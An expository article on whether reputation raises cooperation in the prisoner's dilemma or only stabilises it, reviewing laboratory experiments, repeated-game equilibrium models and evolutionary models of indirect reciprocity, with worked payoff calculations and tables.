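# Whether reputation promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma or only stabilises it once established

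## What the dispute is about and how it can be measured

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other chooses, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Economists, biologists and sociologists use the game to model work that two people could share but that each would rather leave to the other. Much of their research concerns reputation, which players acquire when others can find out how they have behaved before. Groups with such information often cooperate more than groups without it. Some researchers conclude from this that reputation raises cooperation, others that it only keeps an existing level of cooperation from collapsing.

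### The game and its usual course

Four payoffs define the game. Two cooperators earn R each (the reward) and two defectors earn P each (the punishment). When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. The laboratory experiment in *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) used T = 60, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 0 points. In each cell of the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

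| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 40, 40 | 0, 60 |
| Defect | 60, 0 | 20, 20 |

Defecting earns 60 points against a cooperator, where cooperating earns 40, and 20 points against a defector, where cooperating earns nothing. Defection therefore earns 20 points more in either case, but if both players defect for that reason, they get 20 each instead of the 40 each they would get by cooperating. Theorists usually add the condition 2R > T + S, which *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) lists among the standard assumptions. It ensures that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. The condition holds here because 80 exceeds 60.

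The game can also be treated as an exchange of gifts, called the donation game, in which each player decides whether to pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) shows that if both decide at once, the payoffs are R = b − c, T = b, S = −c and P = 0. The table above is the case where c is 20, b is 40 and each player receives an extra 20 points whatever the players choose. Not every prisoner's dilemma can be written this way. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* gives the condition R − S + P − T = 0, which means that cooperating costs a player the same amount whether the partner cooperates or defects.

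Many models and some experiments use the helping game, a one-sided form of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one of the two players makes a decision. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), a donor and a recipient are chosen at random in each round, and the donor may look at the recipient's reputation before deciding whether to help. The population is so large that no pair meets twice, so any return on generosity has to come from third parties.

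In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects. If two players are selfish and know this about each other, they also defect throughout a game with a fixed and known number of rounds, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, hence none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Real players cooperate much more than this. *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that usually between 40 and 60% of players cooperate in the first round of games with a fixed number of rounds, though over 80% of its own participants did.

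Cooperation tends to decline when people play repeatedly without identifiable partners. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, write that cooperation in social dilemma experiments starts higher than selfishness would predict and then declines, though it rarely disappears altogether. They describe this decline as one of the two firm regularities in such experiments. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, sorted 162 Spanish students into four groups by altruism and reasoning ability and had them play ten single-round games against changing, anonymous partners whose history they could not see. Cooperation fell in all four groups, and in three of them it reached zero between the fifth and the ninth game. When the same students then played ten rounds with one fixed partner, cooperation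 held at roughly 40 to 60% until the last round.

There are two main explanations for why cooperation decays. One, the learning account, is that players are mostly selfish but take a few rounds to learn that defection earns more. The other is that most people are conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if others do but give slightly less than they expect to receive. Expectations then keep falling even in a group with no free-riders. To separate the two explanations, Andreozzi and colleagues asked 134 students, in each of ten periods, how they would respond to every possible move by a partner. Fewer than a third of those who began by matching the partner's move exactly were still mostly doing so in the last five periods, whereas 77% of those who began as unconditional defectors were still mostly defecting unconditionally. Disappointed expectations therefore can't explain all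 of the decay, because many people gave up conditional cooperation itself.

How reputation could help depends on why cooperation decays. If it decays because conditional cooperators cannot tell whom to trust, information about others might stop the decay directly. If it decays because people learn that defection is profitable, information will help only where it makes defection less profitable.

### Reputation, reciprocity and partner choice

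In this dispute, reputation means information about a player's past actions that reaches people who may deal with that player later. Reviews often define it more broadly. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* (Giardini, Balliet and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of evaluations that people hold about someone's qualities, and *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) also includes attributes other than cooperativeness. Experiments on the prisoner's dilemma mostly use only a record of past play, such as a partner's last move or the share of rounds in which that partner cooperated.

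The second half of the definition excludes information about people whom players cannot recognise later. In one arm of their experiment, Andreozzi and colleagues told first movers how their partner would have answered each possible move, but everyone then drew a new anonymous partner. The information therefore did not count as reputation, and it had no detectable effect on how many players chose conditional strategies.

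If Ben defects against Anna and she then defects against him, that is direct reciprocity, which requires only Anna's own memory. If Ben defects against Carla and Anna defects against him because of it, that is indirect reciprocity, which requires information about Ben's conduct to reach Anna. Anna might also stop playing with Ben and play with Carla instead. This is partner choice, which requires rules that let players end one tie or form another.

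Some economists, including Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, speak of "building a reputation" with a single partner over many rounds. This usage is somewhat confusing because nobody outside the pair sees that record, so the mechanism is direct reciprocity. Researchers can add third-party information to direct reciprocity, as Corten and colleagues did in an experiment with groups of six. Some players saw only the outcomes of their own games, while others saw the outcomes of every game in the group. A reputation condition is an arm of such an experiment, defined by whose behaviour players can see and how much of it.

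Partner choice needs separate treatment because it changes the consequences of a bad record. Giardini and colleagues contrast two families of theory. Models of indirect reciprocity assume that players are paired at random, so a defector can lose help but not partners. Models of competitive altruism assume that people choose their partners and compete to look worth choosing. An experiment that introduces reputation and partner choice together cannot separate their effects, which can differ. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior* (2016), reputation raised cooperation only once it also determined who was selected.

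### The claim and the five questions inside it

The disputed claim is that groups need reputation to keep cooperation stable, but that the amount of reputation has little effect on the level of cooperation.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018) put it in roughly these terms in a short letter, *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, had given the more usual reading a year earlier: in theoretical models reputation can help cooperation to evolve, and in experiments people cooperate more when others can see what they do. The two statements sound like opposites, but it is hard to find a result that one of them predicts and the other forbids. Part of the trouble is loose wording. The letter's title speaks of cooperation "emerging" and its conclusion of cooperation being "stable",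 while *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* credits reputation with letting cooperation "evolve and stabilize" in a single breath. "Promote or stabilise" runs together at least five questions:

- (a) Is the starting level higher with reputation than without it?
- (b) Does cooperation rise over the rounds, or at least decay more slowly?
- (c) Is the average over all rounds higher?
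- (d) Does a lot of information do more than a little?
- (e) In evolutionary models, can cooperation spread while cooperators are still rare, or can it only persist once they are common?

The starting level in (a) is the share of cooperative choices in round 1. Nobody has a record yet, so apart from chance, conditions can differ only because of what players read in the instructions and what they expect to follow from it. A higher start is therefore evidence of foresight. In the experiments that Perc and colleagues review, people open with cooperation more often when they are more likely to meet the same partner again. Corten and colleagues tested as a separate hypothesis whether the prospect of being seen by third parties has the same effect, but they measured cooperation in each pair's first meeting, not in the first round. With two partners per period out of five possible ones, a given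 pair has a 40% chance of meeting in any period and first meets in period 2.5 on average. By then, players who can see every game may already know something about each other, so this measure only approximates the starting level.

Fitting a line through all the rounds can give a misleading answer to question (b). In the experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues, cooperation dwindled with changing partners but held steady for nine rounds with a fixed one. Yet their statistical model, which also accounts for what players expected from others, estimates similar falls in the odds of cooperating: about 34% per round with changing partners and 27 to 31% with a fixed one. A sharp drop in the last round is enough to make a fitted line slope downward, and cooperation does tend to drop then if players know when the game ends. Experimenters therefore commonly leave out the final rounds; Corten and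 colleagues dropped five of forty. The early rounds are also a problem, because records take time to form. *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, which reports an experiment with reshuffled partners, acknowledges that cooperation could have collapsed before its reputation system had developed enough to matter.

Most studies first report average cooperation, which addresses question (c). An average combines the starting level with the trend, and an invented example shows how misleading this can be. Three groups play 20 rounds. Group A begins at 60% cooperation and falls evenly to 20%. Group B stays at 60% throughout, and Group C stays at 80%.

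| Group | Round 1 | Round 20 | Change per round (points) | Average, 20 rounds | Average, first 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | −2.1 | 40% | 50.5% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Group B beats group A by 20 points on average, although it neither started higher nor rose. Group C beats group B by the same 20 points, entirely because of where it started. For any path that follows a straight line over N rounds,

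average = starting level + (N − 1)/2 × change per round.

With 20 rounds the multiplier is 9.5. Group A loses 40 points over 19 steps, about 2.1 per step, so its average is 9.5 times that, or 20 points, below its starting level. The length of an experiment also affects the conclusion, because the longer people play, the more a purely stabilising effect looks like a large increase in cooperation. Had the experimenter stopped after ten rounds, the gap between A and B would have been 9.5 points, while the gap between B and C would still have been 20.

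Suppose now that group A plays without reputation and group B plays with it. A researcher who compares B with A will report that reputation raised cooperation by 20 points. Another, who compares B with its own first round, will report that reputation did not raise cooperation but prevented a decline. Both describe the data correctly, and an average alone cannot settle their dispute. This is harder still when cooperation starts high, because a group that opens at 90% has almost no room to rise, and the only visible benefit reputation can bring is to prevent a decline.

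Answering question (d) requires at least two conditions with reputation. Suppose a further group sees a much longer record than B does and also stays at 60%. Then reputation slows decay and raises the average, but a longer record adds nothing. Cuesta and colleagues claim to find this pattern. If the group with the longer record behaved like C instead, the claim would be false. Comparing some information with none answers a different question from comparing much with little, and experimenters do not always agree on which comparison they have run. The 2018 letter, for example, is a complaint that a condition labelled as having no reputation still showed players their partners' last move. In the experiment by Corten and colleagues, even players with the least information could look up everything their own partners had done to them. The comparison there measures what third-party news adds to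 direct reciprocity. If it showed no difference, direct reciprocity might already have produced most of the effect that reputation could have.

Evolutionary models replace rounds with generations. Strategies that earn more become more common, and a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a few players with another strategy cannot displace it. Showing that a strategy is stable does not explain how it became common. A strategy that rewards good reputations may thrive among cooperators but fail when its few users are surrounded by defectors. When Takács and colleagues report that eight rules for assigning reputations can maintain cooperation despite mutation and error, they answer the second half of (e) but not the first. Laboratory experiments can hardly answer the first half either. If about half the players cooperate in round 1, cooperators are never rare, and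 the group starts with a level of cooperation that an evolutionary model would first have to explain.

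## Repeated-game theory: when a known record makes cooperation possible

Game theorists assume that players are selfish and ask when they would still cooperate. The usual answer is that players cooperate when they would lose more later by defecting than they would gain now. Records of past play matter because they determine how many people can punish a defector, and how soon.

### The Raub and Weesie model

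Raub and Weesie (1990), in *Reputation and Efficiency in Social Interactions*, worked out what changes when third parties learn of a defection. In their model, members of a group play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, one pair at a time, with no known last round. Corten and colleagues adapted the model for their groups of six, with two partners per round, and the calculations below use their version.

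Players value later payoffs less than present ones. With a discount parameter β between 0 and 1, 10 points in the next round are worth 10β points now, and 10 points in the round after that are worth 10β². The parameter can also represent the chance that the game continues for another round. Under this reading, a game with β = 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average.

Every player follows a trigger strategy. Anna cooperates with Ben until she learns that he has defected, then defects against him forever. In the "atomized" condition, players see only their own games, so if Ben defects against Carla, he loses only her cooperation. In the "embedded" condition, everyone sees all games, so he loses the cooperation of the whole group.

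Trigger strategies form an equilibrium if no player can gain by being the only one to abandon them. In the embedded condition, the payoffs are T = 60, R = 40, P = 20 and S = 0. If Ben defects against everyone, he earns 60 instead of 40 in each game of the first round, and 20 instead of 40 in each game after that. For each game, he gains 20 points at first, and his later losses are worth 20β/(1 − β) today. Cooperating is better if those losses exceed 20, which requires β > 1/2.

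In the atomized condition, Ben pays for defecting against Carla only when he meets Carla again. The chance π that a given pair meets in a round is 2/5, or 0.4, so the future loss shrinks to 20πβ/(1 − β). It exceeds 20 if β > 1/(1 + π), which is 5/7. For any payoffs, the conditions are:

embedded: β > (T − R) / (T − P)

atomized: β > (T − R) / [(T − P) − (R − P)(1 − π)]

Selfish players can sustain cooperation in the embedded condition if they expect the game to last more than 2 rounds, and in the atomized condition if they expect more than 3.5. With the same payoffs and two partners per round, this gap widens as the group grows, because a defector in a larger group takes longer to meet a past victim again.

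| Group size | π | Embedded threshold | Atomized threshold | Average game length needed if atomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 3.5 rounds |
| 21 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 11 rounds |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 51 rounds |

If everyone played everyone else in every round, π would be 1 and the two thresholds would be equal. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general reason, which is that when a player defects against all partners at once, the gain and the loss both grow in proportion to the number of partners. Third-party information therefore helps only to the extent that news reaches Ben's other partners before Ben would have met Carla again. Consistent with this, Raub and Weesie found that the conditions for cooperation become stricter the longer the news takes to arrive.

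### What the thresholds leave open

A player who expects everyone else to defect loses 20 points by cooperating and gets nothing back. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium in both conditions, whatever the value of β. Corten and colleagues point out that there are also infinitely many equilibria that mix cooperation and defection. This is typical of repeated games. Under a family of results known as the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players who observe one another's actions can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The theorem assumes that the players have somehow agreed on which equilibrium to play. Wolitzky uses a borrowed term, the "missing choreographer", for this gap, and knows of no work on whether agreeing on an equilibrium in a repeated game is harder for large groups.

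The thresholds therefore do not predict a level of cooperation. The hypothesis that embedded groups cooperate more also requires the assumption that people are more likely to settle on cooperation when a wider range of β would support it. Corten and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and predict only the direction of the difference.

Even that difference has firm support in the model only when β lies between 1/2 and 5/7. Trigger strategies fail in both conditions below 1/2 and work in both above 5/7. Experimenters need long games so that records can form, but a game that players expect to last ten rounds is already well above both thresholds. In such a game, selfish players in the model don't need third-party information to cooperate. Corten and colleagues found no effect of information in games of this kind, but that is weaker evidence against the model than it looks.

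Mistakes can even reverse the prediction. Suppose Ben means to cooperate with Carla but presses the wrong key. In the atomized condition, Ben and Carla stop cooperating with each other, but the group's other 14 pairs continue. In the embedded condition, all the others see the mistake and defect when they next meet Ben. Everyone sees those defections too. Because players with trigger strategies ignore the reason for a defection, they also punish those who punished Ben, and soon nobody in the group cooperates.

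Small error rates are enough for this. If six players have two partners each, the group makes 12 choices per round. If 1% of choices go wrong, at least one player slips in about 11% of rounds. After nine rounds, roughly two-thirds of embedded groups would have had a first slip and begun to collapse, while atomized groups would have lost on average 7% of their pairs. Corten and colleagues conclude that with enough noise, information could lower cooperation, or at least make groups differ more from one another towards the end.

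### Reputation as doubt about a partner

Trigger strategies can't sustain cooperation when the last round is known if both players are selfish and know this about each other. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, dropped the assumption that the players know this. Suppose Anna sees a small chance that Ben always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying her previous move. Even a selfish Ben then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player, because the first time he does something else, Anna learns that he is selfish and both defect until the end.

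Kreps and colleagues suggest treating the probability that Anna assigns to Ben playing tit-for-tat as Ben's "reputation". This is a second sense of the word, and it doesn't require a third party to learn anything.

Suppose Anna and Ben have two rounds left and both cooperated in the previous round. Ben is either a tit-for-tat player or a selfish player who will defect in both remaining rounds. Anna will defect in the last round either way, but she will cooperate in this one if she is sure enough that Ben plays tit-for-tat.

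| Anna's last two moves | Ben plays tit-for-tat | Ben defects twice |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, defect | 60 + 20 = 80 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Cooperate, defect | 40 + 60 = 100 | 0 + 20 = 20 |

Cooperating in the second-to-last round loses her 20 points in either case. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, it also gains her 40 points in the final round, because she then defects against a cooperator instead of a defector. If p is the probability that Ben plays tit-for-tat, her expected gain is 40p points, so cooperating is at least as good as defecting when p is at least 1/2.

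Earlier in the game, a lower probability is enough. With n rounds left, cooperating until the last one earns Anna 20(n − 1) points more than constant defection if Ben plays tit-for-tat. If he always defects, she finds out after one round and earns 20 points less, however long the game. She therefore breaks even when p, the probability that Ben plays tit-for-tat, is 1/n, which is 10% with ten rounds to go and 2.5% with forty. This calculation pessimistically assumes that a selfish Ben defects at once. If he imitates tit-for-tat for a while, an even lower probability is enough for Anna to cooperate.

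If Ben defects early, he gains 20 points but loses about 20 in each of the cooperative rounds that would have followed, so he waits until few such rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues prove that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on Anna's initial belief, but not on the length of the game. This result holds in every sequential equilibrium, a standard refinement that requires players to act sensibly at each point of the game, given what they then believe. Their tit-for-tat model gives much more definite predictions than the Raub and Weesie model, because constant defection is no longer an equilibrium if the game is long enough.

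The proven limit is very loose, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge. With the payoffs above and an initial belief of 10%, their proof guarantees that a selfish Ben imitates tit-for-tat, but only for rounds with more than 82 still to play. For short games one has to calculate the equilibrium, which is easier when the players move in turn. *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Cox, Jones and colleagues, 2015) does this for a ten-round game in which Anna moves first and Ben responds. Each player earns 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 12 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the last round Anna can earn 4 for certain by defecting. Cooperating earns her 7 if Ben is a tit-for-tat player and nothing if he is selfish, so to cooperate she must put the probability that he is a tit-for-tat player at 4/7 or higher.

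One round earlier, a selfish Ben whose reputation is below 4/7 has to randomise. If he were certain to cooperate, Anna would learn nothing from his cooperation and would not trust him in the last round. If he were certain to defect, she would take any cooperation as proof that he was a tit-for-tat player, so he would gain by cooperating. He therefore cooperates just often enough that, when he does, her belief rises to exactly 4/7. Working backwards in this way, we find that the belief Anna needs with k rounds left, counting the current one, is (4/7) to the power k. That is 57% in the last round, 33% in the one before and 19% in the one before that. If she starts at 10%, she trusts Ben for six rounds and hesitates from the seventh.

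All this depends on the kind of doubt Anna has. Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each suspect that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. Cooperation until shortly before the end is again an equilibrium, but only if both players have this doubt. There are also once more equilibria without lasting cooperation. Cooperation is possible even if Anna knows that Ben is selfish, as long as Ben is not sure that she knows. He then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling her, and she plays along because she benefits.

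More information can destroy cooperation in this model. If Anna could look up Ben's earlier games and see that he always defected near the end, she would know that he was selfish, and both should defect from the first round. Cox and colleagues designed an experiment to test this implication, one of several tests with fixed partners. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) had earlier compared reputation building with altruism as explanations for cooperation.

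### Communities of strangers

In a large community people seldom meet the same partner twice, and they may not recognise him if they do. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, nevertheless found an equilibrium in which strangers cooperate without any records. Each player cooperates until someone defects against them, and from then on defects against everybody. If Ben defects against Carla, she defects against her later partners, they defect against theirs, and eventually Ben meets partners who defect against him. If he is patient enough, this prospect deters him.

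Reputation is therefore not strictly necessary for cooperation to be an equilibrium. But the mechanism is slow, because the number of defectors can at most double each round. In a community of 1,000, defection needs at least ten rounds to reach everyone. It is also doubtful that a player who meets a defector would start defecting. After Ben's defection, Carla knows that nearly everyone else still cooperates, and she can delay the collapse by continuing to cooperate. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that Kandori could show she would defect only by assuming that cooperating with a defector lowers her payoff enough, and that the loss required becomes implausibly large as the community grows.

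Ellison (1994) got round this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* by making the punishment milder. In one version, a public random draw occasionally triggers an amnesty, after which all players cooperate again. The chance of an amnesty is just high enough to leave Ben indifferent about defecting first. Carla then prefers to defect, because one more defector does less harm once defection is already spreading. If players are patient enough, this works for any prisoner's dilemma, and small, independent mistakes do little damage.

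Stubborn defectors have a much larger effect. Wolitzky reports that if each player has some fixed chance, however small, of being someone who always defects, average payoffs in a large anonymous population are close to those of universal defection, no matter how patient the other players are. When some people always defect, one more defector hardly changes what others experience, so hardly anyone punishes him.

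Records let players single out the defector. *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) showed that a large community can sustain cooperation even if players see only their current partner's past actions. In the paper's equilibrium, players are always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so they are willing to base their choice on the partner's record.

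With the payoffs used above, knowing only a partner's last move is enough for an equilibrium of this kind. Anna loses 20 points by cooperating, whatever her partner does. Suppose cooperating raises the probability that her next partner cooperates by h. A partner's cooperation is worth 40 points to her, so her expected gain is 40h points one round later, or 40hβ now. She is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if h = 1/(2β). With β = 0.9, players must be 56 percentage points more likely to cooperate with someone who cooperated last time than with someone who defected. Since h cannot exceed 1, β must be at least 1/2, which is the Raub and Weesie threshold for players who see every game in the group.

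Indifference is a weak motive, though, because it gives Anna no positive reason to treat a defector worse than a cooperator. She has such a reason only if the loss of future cooperation that follows a defection is greater than T − R, her gain from defecting against a cooperator, but less than P − S, her gain from defecting against a defector. If records show only what a player did and not to whom, the loss is the same in both cases, so T − R must be smaller than P − S. In the example both gains are 20, so Anna is willing to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors only if she is indifferent.

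This difficulty disappears if the record also shows what Ben's partners did to him, because the community can then punish his defections against cooperators and excuse those against defectors. Wolitzky describes a scheme in which players keep a good record as long as each of their past games ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Two players with good records cooperate, and everyone defects against a player with a bad one. If players are patient enough, this sustains cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma. Kandori had proved a similar result for communities in which each member carries a label that others update by a fixed rule.

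### How much of a record is enough

In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) studied players who each see a small random sample of their partner's past actions. They asked how much players need to see to sustain cooperation when a few people follow fixed habits regardless of payoffs. The presence of these few people eliminates both the contagion equilibria and those based on indifference, except in the borderline case where T − R equals P − S. Their fixed habits make a record useful for predicting what a partner will do next, so players are no longer indifferent about how to respond to it.

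If T − R is greater than P − S, universal defection is the only equilibrium, however many of a partner's past actions players see. Defecting is then most tempting against people who are likely to cooperate, so players treat someone with a record full of defections better than someone with a clean record. This result assumes that players respond only to their partner's past actions. If they can also use the date or their own history, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

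If P − S is greater, observing two actions is enough to make cooperation possible. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more, while after seeing one, some cooperate and others defect. Observing more than two actions does not make any other outcome possible. Observing one action is enough only if the temptation to defect is modest, because part of the population cooperates after seeing a single defection, and a constant defector can exploit them.

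The table applies their results to three games, all with R = 40 and P = 20. "Yes" means cooperation can be an equilibrium. Universal defection can always be an equilibrium.

| What players see of a partner's past | Condition for cooperation | T = 60, S = −10 | T = 60, S = 10 | T = 90, S = −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | T − R < P − S and T − R ≤ R − P | yes | no | no |
| Two or more actions | T − R < P − S | yes | no | yes |
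| Two or more games, with both players' actions | T − R < (R − S)/2 | yes | no | no |
| Only actions towards cooperators | none | yes | yes | yes |

In the game in the last column, players can sustain cooperation if they see only their partner's past actions, but not if they also see what the partner's past opponents did. The temptation to defect is so large that a defector must expect punishment more than half the time. Most defections against cooperators then come from ordinary players who were punishing somebody. Such a defection is therefore a weaker sign that a player will defect again than a defection against a defector is. Players do best to punish those who defected against defectors rather than those who defected against cooperators, so the deterrent disappears. A record that leaves out everything a player did to defectors sustains cooperation in all three games.

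The example with T = 60 and S = 0 lies exactly on the boundary in the second and third rows. Lowering S by 10 points gives the game in which every kind of record works, and raising it by 10 gives the game in which only one does. Two experimenters who chose slightly different payoffs could therefore find opposite effects of the same information even if neither made a mistake.

### Starting levels and decay

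Players who settle on trigger strategies cooperate from the first round. In the Raub and Weesie model, third-party information can raise the starting level of cooperation, but only if it leads people to expect cooperation where they would otherwise have expected defection. It cannot make cooperation rise over the rounds, because these players never forgive, and it can speed up the decline if they make mistakes. In Kandori's communities, cooperation declines slowly after a first defection, then faster. In Ellison's, the decline lasts until the next amnesty.

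The model of Kreps and colleagues implies that cooperation starts high, stays high for a long time and collapses shortly before the end. Longer games should open with more cooperation, because a belief of 1/n is enough for players to start cooperating. The collapse depends on how many rounds are left, not on how many the players have already played. If cooperation instead declined because people gradually learned to defect or lost faith in others, the decline should start early.

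Heller and Mohlin study populations that have been interacting for so long that there is no first round, so their results do not address the starting level of cooperation. An equilibrium based on the partner's last move is compatible with any starting level, since everyone is indifferent in round 1, and with almost any course after that. With β again at 0.9, a group that opens at 50% cooperation can move in either direction. If players always cooperate with those who cooperated last time, and 44% of the time with those who did not, cooperation rises to 72% in the second round and 85% in the third. If they cooperate 56% of the time with cooperators and never with defectors, it falls to 28% and then 15%. Both groups have the same information, and in both, the cooperation rate is 56 percentage points higher towards cooperators than towards defectors.

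## Evolutionary models: whether reputation can start cooperation among defectors

Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through offspring or imitation, can be used to study whether a few players who take reputation into account earn enough to multiply when nearly everyone defects. Equilibrium analysis leaves this question open.

### The smallest share that can grow

Most later work builds on the model in Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). Members of a large population meet at random to play the donation game, almost never with the same partner twice. Defectors never help. Discriminators help everyone except partners they know to have a bad reputation. A player knows a partner's reputation with probability q.

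Suppose first that refusing a known defector does not harm a player's own reputation. Discriminators then always have a good reputation and defectors a bad one. If both partners decide at once, the row player earns on average:

| | Partner is a discriminator | Partner is a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| Defector | b(1 − q) | 0 |

A discriminator pays c to a defector only if she fails to recognise him, which happens with probability 1 − q. If discriminators make up a share x of the population, they earn more than defectors by

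x(b − c) − (1 − x)c(1 − q) − xb(1 − q) = xq(b − c) − c(1 − q).

This is positive if

x > c(1 − q) / [q(b − c)].

With b = 3 and c = 1, the required share of discriminators is 1/2 when q is 0.5, and 1/8 when q is 0.8. Discriminators take over if they start above that share and die out if they start below it. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, call such a system bistable, meaning which strategy wins depends on the initial mix.

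The required share is below 100% only if q is greater than c/b. In the example, discriminators, once common, can resist defectors if players know more than a third of their partners' reputations. Nowak and Sigmund compare this condition to Hamilton's rule, under which animals evolve to help relatives if their relatedness exceeds c/b.

Better information lowers the share of discriminators needed for cooperation to spread, but that share reaches zero only when q = 1. For any q between c/b and 1, reputation can sustain cooperation when discriminators are common but cannot start it when they are very rare. Even with excellent records, q stays below 1 because nobody has a record in the first round. If players live for ten rounds and know every record from the second round on, q averages 0.9 and the required share is 5.6%, or six players in a population of 100, so the barrier may be low.

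### When refusing help costs a good name

Nowak and Sigmund's own model is less favourable to discriminators. They used a rule called image scoring, under which a player's reputation depends only on what they did, not on whom they did it to. If Anna refuses to help Ben because he is a defector, she gets a bad reputation, just as he did.

Under image scoring, Anna gives up c when she helps and gains a good reputation. In a long game, that reputation brings her b only if the next donor she meets is a discriminator (probability x) who knows it (probability q). Helping therefore benefits her on average if bqx > c, or x > c/(bq). With b = 3 and c = 1 again, the two rules compare as follows.

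| q | Share needed if refusing a defector is harmless | Share needed under image scoring, long games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 42% |
| 1 | none | 33% |

In short games the barrier is higher, and even perfect information no longer removes it. According to Nowak and Sigmund's payoff formulas, discriminators need a share of 41% when q = 1 and games last ten rounds on average. They cannot resist defectors at any share unless the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c), which is 2 rounds at q = 1 and 5 rounds at q = 0.5.

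Cooperation can also collapse after discriminators have won. In a population without defectors, discriminators help everyone, so players who help unconditionally do just as well. Their share can grow by chance, a process biologists call random drift. Nowak and Sigmund worked out the consequences for a version in which everyone gives and receives once per round and discriminators know all records after the first round. With two rounds per lifetime and the payoffs above, the fate of a few invading defectors depends on how many discriminators remain:

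- If more than two-thirds of the population are discriminators, the defectors die out at once.
- If the share is between one-half and two-thirds, the defectors spread at first by exploiting the unconditional cooperators. As these become rarer, the discriminators gain the upper hand and the defectors disappear, leaving a larger share of discriminators than before.
- If the share is below one-half, the defectors take over.

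Frequent invasions by defectors can therefore protect cooperation, because each failed invasion restores the share of discriminators. Defectors are most dangerous when they stay away long enough for that share to drift below one-half.

If players sometimes fail to help when they mean to, discriminators and unconditional cooperators no longer earn the same, and selection pushes the two towards a particular mix. In their 2005 review, Nowak and Sigmund report that all three strategies can then coexist if discriminators are common enough at the start, although chance fluctuations may eventually destroy the balance. If there are too few discriminators, defectors take over, as they do without mistakes.

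### Rules that excuse a justified refusal

The obvious way to fix image scoring is to excuse donors who refuse to help a recipient with a bad reputation. The economist Robert Sugden had proposed such a rule, called standing, in 1986. Later researchers added others, which differ in how they judge a donor who meets a recipient with a bad reputation. *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017) compares four rules.

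| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Anna can refuse Ben without losing her good name, as the first calculation assumed. But observers must know Ben's reputation as well as what Anna did. His reputation depends on the people he met before, and theirs on the people they had met.

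Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched systematically for strategies that sustain cooperation and are evolutionarily stable. They let the judgement of a donor depend on the donor's reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. Each has two values, which makes eight situations and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules of judgement. A player must also decide whether to help in each of the four combinations of their own and their partner's reputation, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules of action. Of the 256 × 16 = 4,096 resulting strategies, they found only eight that meet both criteria, now known as the "leading eight".

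All eight strategies agree on five of the eight situations. Helping a good recipient makes the donor good, and refusing one makes the donor bad, whatever the donor's previous reputation. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The remaining three judgements can each be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 strategies. Standing and stern judging are among them, but image scoring and shunning are not.

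These are the eight rules that Takács and colleagues credit with maintaining cooperation. The calculation at the start of this section assumed the more favourable kind of rule, yet it still suggests that a few users of such a rule could not succeed among defectors unless information were perfect.

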